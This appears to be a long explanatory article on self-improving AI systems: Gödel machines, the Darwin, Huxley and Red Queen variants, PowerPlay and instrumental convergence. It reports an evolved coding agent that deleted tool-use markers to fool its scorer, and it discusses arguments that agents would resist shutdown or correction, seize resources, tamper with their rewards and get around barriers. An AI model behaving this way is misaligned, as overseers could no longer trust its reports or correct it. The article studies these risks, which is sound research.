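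For example, suppose a learner changed itself at step 1,000, when it had 100 points, and again at step 2,000, when it had 400. The algorithm runs at step 3,000:

| Total points at step 3,000 | Average over whole life | Average since first change | Average since second change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Keep both changes |
| 600 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Undo the second change and keep the first |

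Every average is calculated up to the present, so an early change gets credit for later ones that build on it. If the first change made the learner better at finding the second, the points earned after step 2,000 count in favour of both. A change that passes one check can also fail a later one.

The algorithm can't find out what would have happened without a change. If rewards become easier to get at step 1,000 for some unrelated reason, the change made at that step will look like a success. The learner can't repeat the same 2,000 steps with its old policy to check.

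Schmidhuber writes that the method worked well in challenging experiments, at a time when the same computation cost 100,000 times as much as in 2020. But statistical evidence could not guarantee the best changes, which led him to the Gödel machine. Another limitation is that the success-story algorithm can undo a harmful change only after it has done damage, whereas a Gödel machine with suitable axioms could reject the change in advance.

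The 2020 survey even calls the older method "a computationally stable Gödel machine". Both edit themselves and are designed to increase long-run reward, but the older method lacks the proof that is central to the Gödel machine.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

By 2025, language models could edit large programs, which made them a much better source of candidate rewrites than random changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to improve a coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The system could change parts of this program such as its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps, but it could not change the language model itself.

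The researchers started with one simple agent that had two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. The system put this agent in an archive and then repeated four steps:

1. It chose a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made that improvement to its own code, which produced a new agent.
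4. The system tested the new agent and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

This acceptance test is very lenient. A new agent joins the archive even if it scores much worse than its parent. It may also fail tasks its parent could do, which PowerPlay's strict rule would forbid. Even so, only 51% of the new agents passed.

The choice of parent is more selective. Each agent gets a weight, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to that weight:

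weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first factor rises with the agent's score, and rises fastest around 50%. The second falls with every working child the agent already has. For an archive of three agents, the formula gives these chances:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
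| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system is more likely to pick B next because it has already explored A. C also has a reasonable chance. Keeping lower-scoring agents can lead to better ones later. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded those versions.

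Running an agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, cost about $350, so testing proceeded in stages. Every new agent started with ten tasks, and those that could edit code went on to 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two went on to another 140.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Some of the useful changes were ordinary, such as letting the file tool show selected lines and replace a single passage, or having the agent make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best.

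Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. They used SWE-bench and Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller tasks in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
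| The archive holds only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the progress didn't depend on agents getting better at improving themselves. The other 11 points suggest, less conclusively, that better agents make better edits. The researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system's SWE-bench run also cost about twice as much as the run in which the starting agent made every edit.

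Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. The best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only a little over one point with each of two other models.

The SWE-bench scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the scores, since every version used the same language model and the same kind of tasks.

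### Gödel Agent and HyperAgents

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left both fixed because searching for better ones would have taken far more computation.

Other designs let the system change more of itself. Ren and colleagues explain that Gödel Agent, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it is running. The same agent works on tasks and rewrites itself, including the code that does the rewriting. Like the Gödel machine, it can edit its own code, but it does not require a proof before making a change.

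HyperAgents (2026), whose designers include two from the Darwin team, applies the idea to an archive. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry in that archive as a program with one agent that does tasks and another that makes edits, both of which can be changed. HyperAgents also works outside programming, and one of its tasks is to design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups HyperAgents with Gödel Agent because both can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This ability brings them closer to Schmidhuber's single level of self-improvement.

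Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks Gödel Agent practises may not require the skills it needs to edit itself. For example, an agent that gets better at answering questions about a text may be no better at changing a program. To avoid this problem, they used programming tasks, assuming that an agent that scored higher on these tasks would also be better at improving itself.

### Rating an agent by its descendants

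Wang, Piękos and colleagues, from Schmidhuber's current group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). They compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score predicts the descendants perfectly, and a correlation of 0 that it doesn't help predict them at all. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. High-scoring agents often had disappointing descendants, while some mediocre agents had excellent ones.

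Their own system takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley and his idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. It rates an agent by the share of tests that its whole clade has passed:

| Agent | Its own tests | Its children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 30, or 60% |

If both have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to choose A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B.

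To choose an agent, the system draws a random number for each one, centred near its clade's pass rate, and makes a new version of the agent with the highest number. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so the system sometimes picks an agent it has little data on. As the budget runs out, the system narrows the draws and more often picks the agents that look best.

It also separates making agents from testing them. At each step it either creates one new agent or runs one existing agent on one task. After N tests, it creates a new agent only if it has at most N^0.6 agents, which is about 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800. An agent that fails its first few tasks gets few further tests, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine would still test it on the whole batch.

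### The theorem about the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues connect this rating to Schmidhuber's design with a theorem. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the final agent that the search would select from its clade. The theorem is that anyone who knew this value exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the score of the final agent matters, and the machine earns nothing before the end.
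- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or what happened earlier.
- Proofs cost nothing, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.
- The machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the machine always has a current agent and one modified version of it. It chooses one of the two to continue from and can't return to earlier agents. The value of choosing an agent is therefore its clade metaproductivity, the expected score of the final agent its line produces.

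Suppose the current agent scores 50% and the modified version scores 45%, but continuing from the current agent would lead to an average final score of 55%, while continuing from the modified version would lead to 60%. A Gödel machine would accept the modified version despite its lower current score. Someone who knew these two averages, which are the agents' values of clade metaproductivity, would do the same.

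Much like the proof of Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, this proof is short because the quantity already includes the value of everything that happens later. But the assumptions remove most of what makes a Gödel machine hard to build. The machine assumed here uses no resources to find proofs, can repeat any test, and has a complete description of its utility function.

Nobody knows the exact values either, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates them from tests of existing descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so its rating depends only on its own results. The estimate is also an average over the clade, while the theorem concerns the agent that the search finally selects. The system partly compensates for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The theorem gives a good reason to estimate this quantity, but it doesn't guarantee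 that the estimate is close.

### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

In practice, the clade rating predicted the best descendant better than an agent's own score did. Its correlations were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when the researchers gave more weight to agents with more tests. Without this weighting, its lead on SWE-bench was much smaller, at 0.51 compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each method also rated only the agents it had produced, so these figures come from different sets of agents.

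Wang and colleagues then gave three systems the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests. The third was the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system that always edits the best agent so far:

| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench computing time | Polyglot score | Polyglot computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 hours |
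| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

The new system solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The time savings are much clearer. The new system needed less than half as much time as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, partly because it could make and test many agents at once.

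A larger run, using all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Wang and colleagues then tried the best agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. This is better evidence of real improvement than the score on the tasks used in the search. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. That result supports the claim that the system had reached the level of human designers on this kind of task, though its lead over SWE-agent was a single task.

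### Gains that come from luck

All these systems try many agents and keep the best, so some of the apparent improvement is luck. Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and a system tests each one on 60 tasks. Their scores will typically be off by six or seven points, and the best of the 80 will score about 65%. Viewed alone, that score would look like a 15-point gain, even though all the agents are equally good.

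The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot probably include an effect of this kind. The best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which nobody had selected for its score, solved about the same share of both (14.0% and 14.2%). About two thirds of the gain carried over to the full benchmark, and the rest came from luck or from changes that suited the search tasks in particular.

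The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores its final candidates more cautiously. Each agent's score is a pass rate that its true pass rate should exceed with 99% probability. An agent that has passed 9 of 10 tests scores about 53%, and one that has passed 80 of 100 scores about 69%, so the second is preferred despite its lower observed pass rate. This guards against short lucky streaks, but it scores each agent separately and does not directly adjust for how many agents had a chance to be lucky.

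Another safeguard is to set some tasks aside and accept a change only if it does better on those. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) warns that this certifies an improvement only if the range of agents the system could reach remains limited. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows why. To be 95% sure that every agent's measured pass rate is within 5 percentage points of its true one, it is enough to have this many independent test tasks:

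| Agents the system could reach | Test tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 80, fixed in advance | 1,614 |
| Every program of 1,000 bits | About 139,000 |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly, by about 139 each time the number of possible agents doubles. But 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of code, and a self-editing agent can be thousands of times longer. Counting only the agents the system builds is not enough if results on the same tasks influence what it builds next, because it may gradually adapt to those tasks. The inequality gives a conservative estimate, so fewer tasks may be enough in practice, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

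The same paper proposes a limit on the total size of the training steps for learners that change how they train. The limit keeps their performance on new cases close to their performance on old ones, but it also restricts how far they can change.

A good test result is weaker evidence when it is the best of a thousand. A Gödel machine doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof remains valid however many attempts failed before it.

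### Gaming the test

A rewrite can also raise the score without doing what the designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in a language model. The model sometimes made up results from a tool it had not used, such as a report that all tests had passed.

The scoring program detected made-up tool results using special markers that the agent's code recorded whenever the model really used a tool. One new agent quickly got the maximum score of 2 because it had removed the markers from its records, so the scoring program missed the results that the model still made up. Another agent made real progress on the problem and scored 1.67. A system that selected agents only by score would have chosen the one that had disabled the check.

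The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the scoring code from them. Such cases were more common when the agents could see the code. The researchers found this case by reading the changes, which is fairly easy because the archive records every agent's ancestry. They also ran all agents in isolated environments with strict time limits.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If the utility function rewards a clean record, a Gödel machine may be able to prove that deleting the markers is useful.

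### Evaluators that evolve

A fixed test also limits how far a system can improve. Once agents pass nearly all the tasks, the test can no longer distinguish good changes from useless ones. Some kinds of work, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test.

Iacob and colleagues tried to solve both problems by improving the evaluators along with the agents. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. In this system, an evaluator is an AI agent that reviews papers, grades proofs or checks code. It is part of the same editable program as the agents it evaluates, so a single rewrite can improve both.

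Changing the evaluator constantly would make scores impossible to compare, so the system divides the search into epochs and uses one frozen evaluator to grade all the work in each. During an epoch, it also develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples that people have labelled, such as papers that were accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on these examples.

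The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Suppose a coding agent has passed 60% of its automatic tests and the old reviewer has approved 90% of its work, for an average of 75%. After the change, only the 60% counts. If the new reviewer then approves 50% of the work, the average falls to 55%, and another agent may move ahead.

Regrading old work could take a lot of computation. Regrading everything after each of 1,000 evaluations would take about 500,000 gradings. If regrading happens only at the end of each epoch, and each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the one before, the total is at most 2,000 gradings.

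Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a new evaluator can be than the one it replaces. If every evaluator's measured accuracy is within 3 points of its true accuracy, the new evaluator can be at most 6 points less accurate than the old one. The worst case occurs when the old one's measurement is 3 points too low and the new one's is 3 points too high. This guarantee is much weaker than the Gödel machine's, and it applies to the evaluator's accuracy on the labelled examples, not to the agents it grades.

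They compared their system with a baseline that combined HyperAgents' editable programs with the Huxley search and kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a newer and harder programming benchmark, the Red Queen coder solved 82.1% of tasks kept out of the search, and the baseline's coder solved 75.0%. Both coders used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The Red Queen search still used automatic tests, and the evolving code reviewer provided additional feedback.

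The results for writing papers are harder to interpret. Four AI reviewers judged papers by the two systems' writers, after searches of similar cost:

| Reviewer | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Red Queen writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 2% |
| HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 43% |
| Baseline's own reviewer | 64% | 81% |
| Red Queen's own reviewer | 10% | 29% |
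| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

All four AI reviewers accepted more papers by the Red Queen writer. But one reviewer accepted 2% of these papers and another 81%, so at least one of them must be a very poor judge. No human reviewers saw the papers, which makes it hard to tell whether the writer had learned to write better papers or to please AI reviewers.

Iacob and colleagues found that the baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To reduce this bias, they collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human labels 80% of the time. The method assumes that the collected papers were bad, so if AI systems begin to write excellent papers, it could train reviewers to reject good work.

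On olympiad mathematics, the researchers found no clear difference between the best Red Queen agent and a system designed by people. The agent's proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and the other system's averaged 4.07, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 points for each. The order reversed when the researchers left out their own grader.

The framework also allows the tasks to change. In one experiment, agents designed rewards for training the simulated robot to walk, and after the first epoch the system put larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path. The researchers then used the reward designs to train the robot to jump, which had not been part of the search. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them.

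Even in this system, the evaluators have to agree with a fixed set of human judgments. People can often judge work that no automatic test can, so using their judgments raises the limit on improvement, but doesn't remove it. If an evaluator agreed with every label, the labels would give no further reason to improve it, even if some were wrong. The researchers use the rejected AI papers to push reviewers further, but those also reflect a human decision about what to penalise.

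### What remains of the Gödel machine

The systems differ in how much of themselves they can edit and in how they take the future into account:

| System | What it can edit | How it accounts for long-run value | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm | Its policy, including how it learns | Average reward from each change until now | The rule for undoing changes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent, which also makes the edits | It keeps weaker agents that may have good descendants | The language model, the search and the tests |
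| HyperAgents | The agent that does tasks and the one that makes edits | As in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent, which also makes the edits | Test results of existing descendants | The language model, the search and the tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents that do tasks, agents that make edits, and evaluators | As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, within each epoch | The search, the scoring program and the human labels |

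None of them can guarantee that a change is worth making. They also have a narrower goal than a Gödel machine, whose utility function covers its whole future and accounts for the resources used by every step of computation. The coding benchmarks reward only solved tasks, so the score doesn't reflect that, as Zhang and colleagues report, their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent. If an agent solves 10% more tasks at three times the cost, the Darwin Gödel Machine will score it higher, while a Gödel machine would weigh the extra cost against the extra tasks.

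The Darwin and Huxley systems also keep their language model frozen, a large restriction that a Gödel machine doesn't have. Both teams suggest letting future versions modify the model too. Zhang and colleagues left this out because training models would greatly increase the computation needed to test each candidate.

With a simple standard program around the model, GPT-6 Astra solved 68.8% of the DeepSWE tasks at low effort and 83.0% at high effort. The Red Queen search raised the low-effort score to 82.1% by rewriting that program, which helped about as much as letting the same model think for longer. At high effort, the rewritten program raised the score by less than three points, to 85.7%.

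## Self-improvement as a means and as an end

A Gödel machine improves itself only as long as doing so raises its utility. PowerPlay keeps a change because it is an improvement, even if the improvement serves no other purpose. This difference matters most for a system with a lot of computing power and some control over its environment.

### When improvement pays for a Gödel machine

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine that will live for 100 years may spend ten of them building faster hardware. Suppose it earns nothing while it builds, and afterwards earns reward in proportion to its speed. The new hardware is then worth building only if it beats this speed-up:

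| Years left at the start | Speed-up needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 times |
| 50 | 1.25 times |
| 20 | 2 times |
| 12 | 6 times |
| 10 | No speed-up is enough |

The case for faster hardware can be much stronger when a hard problem offers a single reward at the end. If the solution takes 500 years of computing at the original speed, the machine will never earn the reward on its old hardware. On hardware six times as fast, it could do 540 years' worth of computing in the remaining 90 years.

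Schmidhuber's machine would build this hardware from the physical resources around it. Its utility function doesn't have to reward hardware or resources explicitly, because they help the machine earn whatever the function does reward.

Survival works the same way, and Schmidhuber points out that the utility function takes into account actions that extend the machine's life. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit an hour and has fuel for 1,000 hours. If a five-hour trip would bring back fuel for another 200, the trip raises its total from 1,000 to 1,195. But a machine whose only reward is for settling Goldbach's conjecture gains nothing from staying alive once it has delivered the proof.

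The same formula can favour removing abilities. Say a machine has a million steps left and earns one point, the highest possible reward, each time it presses a lever, which takes ten steps. If its proof searcher uses half the steps, the machine will earn 50,000 points. If it spends 1,000 steps deleting the searcher, it will earn 99,900. A 1% chance that the lever breaks halfway through, when only the searcher could have found another source of reward, would reduce the average earnings after deletion by about 500 points, so the machine should still delete the searcher.

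The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a biological parallel in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). A sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

Self-improvement therefore stops when its expected benefit no longer exceeds the value of the resources it uses, but that may take a very long time. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Suppose success is worth 1,000 units, the chance of a mistake starts at 1%, and each check halves it. The first four checks are worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 units. If each check uses resources worth 1 unit, the agent should stop after three, but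 if checks use no resources, it always has a reason to check again.

A Gödel machine's axioms account for the resources that its actions and computation use, so its designer can penalize that use. Without a penalty, even a modest goal can justify unlimited growth.

### What almost any goal makes useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI in general in a March 2008 talk. His example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a chess-playing robot. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist attempts to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and try to steal resources. It can't win games once it is switched off, and having more computers can help it win more of them.

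Improvements to a system's own software are especially valuable because they last. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, explains that an efficiency gain takes resources once but helps for the rest of the system's life, so the earliest gains are worth the most. The same page describes a "resource balance principle", by which a system divides its resources so that a little more would be equally useful in any of its parts. If an extra step per second would gain a Gödel machine 3 points in the solver and 5 in the proof searcher, the machine should move steps from the solver to the searcher until the gains are equal.

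Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its goals, thinks better, has better technology and controls more resources. Sufficiently intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these things whatever their final goals are. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue a goal without one, as most people do when they file a tax return.

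*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models part of this mathematically. It divides a universe into regions and gives an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's final state. The agent can spend resources in one region and collect them in another. A region of "indifference" is one whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility.

Suppose such a region is a desert. Building solar panels there takes 100 units of energy that the agent isn't using, and the panels later return 300. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding a project like this to a plan never lowers the agent's utility, as long as the project uses only spare resources and returns them. If the extra 200 units let the agent do something better elsewhere, it will prefer a plan that includes the panels, whether or not anyone lives in the desert.

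In this model, the agent trades only while trading gains it more than taking the resources by force would. This counts against the objection that intelligent systems would have to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. The result assumes an agent that can find the best possible plan. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, so it would miss many opportunities to gain resources. But its solver can be any learning program, which could learn to collect resources without proving anything.

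### Keeping the goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, but only if the change counts as an improvement under its present function. Someone asked Schmidhuber whether the machine might switch to a "bogus" function with huge rewards. He replied that it could not, because those rewards would be worth nothing under its present function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this kind of answer works. In its model, each action both does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to give the maximum score whatever happens.

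Suppose the agent expects to win six of its next ten games, at 1 point each. After the command, it would have no reason to play well and would win none. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future:

| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep playing | Enter the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With whichever utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 | Enters the command |
| With its current function, but without expecting its play to change | 6 | 6 | Has no reason to avoid the command |
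| With its current function, expecting its play to change | 6 | 0 | Keeps playing |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the third kind of agent, which anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. The Gödel machine's target theorem meets both conditions. The model leaves out computation time, which matters a great deal to a Gödel machine, but Everitt and colleagues note that some self-modifications could be useful because they save computation.

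Schmidhuber's rule allows for exceptions to goal preservation. In one, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and show it to others because a credible threat deters attacks. Another, which Omohundro and Bostrom both mention, concerns the storage of the utility function itself. If part of the function covers an event with a one-in-a-million chance and 100 points at stake, that part is worth at most 0.0001 points. If storing it uses resources worth more than this, the agent should delete it.

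"Harmless" also has a narrow meaning here, because an agent can keep its goal perfectly and still cheat if the goal is a number it can tamper with. Omohundro's chess robot has a memory register that counts its wins. The robot can add to the register without playing, which helps if its goal is to make the register as large as possible but not if its goal is to win actual games.

Schmidhuber's typical utility function adds up reward inputs, which makes it more like the register. In his sample reward axiom, only an outside input can change the bits that earn points, so the machine can't write to them itself. But a robot might still raise its reward by holding something in front of its own sensor. This would score well under the present utility function, so the rule against bogus utility functions would not stop it.

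The rule also doesn't help if the designers chose the wrong goal, because a machine that protects its utility function from corruption has the same reason to resist corrections to that function.

### PowerPlay's lack of a stopping point

PowerPlay's basic loop has no stopping condition. Its test gives a yes or no answer, so the thousandth new skill counts for as much as the first, and the loop doesn't compare the computation a search takes with the value of what it might find. The system in the paperclip example stops checking when a check takes more resources than it is worth, but PowerPlay would search for a trillion steps to find one more trivial skill if nothing easier were left. Schmidhuber expects new tasks to become harder to find as the solver fills up. If none remains within reach, the system will continue to search without finding any.

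More hardware would delay that point. Schmidhuber allows for versions in which candidate programs can acquire extra processors and storage while they run. He says task time limits in these versions should be measured in seconds on a physical clock instead of computing steps. Suppose a new task has a limit of 100 seconds and the current solver needs 150. A candidate program could show that the current solver fails, take over a second processor, and then show that a changed solver finishes in 75. This would pass the acceptance test as a new skill.

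PowerPlay doesn't plan ahead, so it would not collect processors for possible later use, as Omohundro's chess robot would. It would take them when that was the quickest way to pass the next test. This becomes more likely as the easy tasks run out. If the search needs a trillion steps to find the next skill on the existing hardware, but only a million to find a program that takes over another processor, it will find that program first.

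In the "Words of Caution" section of his paper, Schmidhuber advises against letting a general version of PowerPlay loose in an uncontrolled situation, such as a network of computers on the internet, especially if it can control physical devices or acquire more resources. Unlike an ordinary computer virus, it would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict. Its only drive would be to increase its general ability to solve problems, which he compares to many people seeking more power once they have met their basic needs. He accepts that this drive may sometimes conflict with what people want.

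He also warns that curiosity may harm the system itself. The basic acceptance test offers little protection against this. If a robot learns to jump off a table and breaks its arm, the solver can still produce the right commands for the arm, so it passes when the system replays its old tasks. A Gödel machine with suitable axioms would take into account all the reward it could no longer earn with a broken arm.

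PowerPlay also has no reason of its own to protect its goal, unlike the Gödel machine. In the basic version, the loop stays the same because the candidate programs cannot change it. A system that could reach the hardware running the loop would lose this protection.

### Whether limited resources lead to curiosity

A designer may not have to build in a desire to improve. The title of Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues' 2013 paper, *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, suggests that limited resources are enough. MIRI, introducing its interview with Steunebrink, similarly describes the paper as being about how such agents will "naturally strive" for these qualities.

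Steunebrink and colleagues consider three limited resources: energy, time and input (what the machine observes). A machine that uses less energy is efficient, one that uses less time is effective, and one that describes its observations more compactly is learning. Using less of each resource leaves more for later tasks. The researchers conclude that designers should build in a motivation to keep reducing this use, but they do not show that the motivation appears by itself.

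Steunebrink, Thórisson and others designed AERA, an experience-based system, to work with limited resources. It can turn reliable skills into faster compiled code, but it had no method for deciding what to explore. Steunebrink and colleagues found that they would have to add curiosity, although AERA already contained the parts they needed to do so.

They also explain that curiosity is worthwhile in some worlds because it prepares a machine for tasks that nobody has set yet, assuming the regularities it discovers now will still hold then. In a world that responded completely at random, exploration would teach the machine nothing. Even in a regular world, whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the agent's situation. An agent that cares only about points should not explore for an hour if doing so loses it 10 points and has a 5% chance of revealing something worth 100.

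Bostrom also warns against assuming that a very intelligent machine would have scientific curiosity as a final goal, and he sees no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge it has no use for.

### A means turned into an end

Self-improvement is PowerPlay's goal, but Schmidhuber values it as a means, because he hopes the skills the system learns will help with later tasks. If a Gödel machine could earn no more reward, further self-improvement would serve no purpose, whereas PowerPlay's self-improvement never depended on an outside benefit.

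Animals may have come to like play in a similar way, since play can be useful even if the animal does it for its own sake. Barto, Singh and Lewis take this evolutionary view of motivation in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. They conclude that rewards for doing something for its own sake and rewards for an outside result lie on a continuum.

PowerPlay's variants fall along a similar line. In the basic version, only growth counts. Variant II can reward solving a task set by a person much more than solving a self-invented one, so usefulness counts too. A version in which people set every task would keep little of the original idea.

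It is harder to draw lessons for systems that acquire their goals through training, because Schmidhuber wrote PowerPlay's goal by hand into the loop around the solver. The solver learns to do particular tasks and doesn't need a goal of learning more. In the 2012 experiments, the program around the network did all the searching for new skills. Schmidhuber also suggests a version, not tried in those experiments, in which the solver helps with this search and might learn something closer to a goal of growth.

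PowerPlay therefore shows that a designer can make self-improvement an end in itself, and it shows what sort of behaviour follows from the rule. It is not evidence that training does this by accident. To test that, researchers would have to train a system on an outside reward that self-improvement helps it earn, then change the situation so that further self-improvement lowers its total reward. If the system understood the change and still went on improving itself, that would be some evidence that self-improvement had become an end for it rather than a means.

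### Ways of steering

One way to steer PowerPlay is to insert tasks. In the strict version, every later solver must still pass an inserted task, however much else changes. For example, a robot taught to stop its motors when a red light comes on must keep that skill.

But a task only specifies what the solver must be able to do, so it doesn't prohibit any behavior outright. The solver has to stop at the red light when it receives the identifier for the stopping task, but it can ignore the light during other tasks, such as climbing a shelf, and still pass the test.

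A designer can also restrict the kinds of task the system may invent. Schmidhuber's example is a robot arm whose only permitted goals are to reach a target without measurably bumping into anything. This excludes many harmful tasks, but only as far as the sensors can detect the harm. The restriction also applies only to tasks the system accepts. The search may try thousands of candidates that fail, and although it can undo their changes to its memory, it can't undo physical damage they cause, such as a broken vase.

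Restricting what the programs can reach is safer. The network in the 2012 experiments could do no damage because it could only move a window around a photograph. Such restrictions limit failed candidates as well as successful ones, but they also limit what the system can learn. Schmidhuber acknowledges the trade-off when he writes that PowerPlay's behaviour depends on the limits of its tasks, solvers and programs, and that a fully general version would have few limits.

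Omohundro doubts that barriers can stop a powerful system from modifying itself. He argues that if improving itself serves the system's goals, it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers make it averse to changing its own code, it might build another agent to run the changed code, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only that. Everitt and colleagues likewise think it is more robust to design an agent whose goals give it no reason to make harmful changes than to try to prevent those changes.

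PowerPlay might get past a barrier even though defeating it was never a goal. If a 20-bit program gains a new skill by exploiting a security flaw, and the shortest harmless program that passes the test has 30 bits and takes equally long to run, universal search will find the harmful program about 1,000 times sooner.

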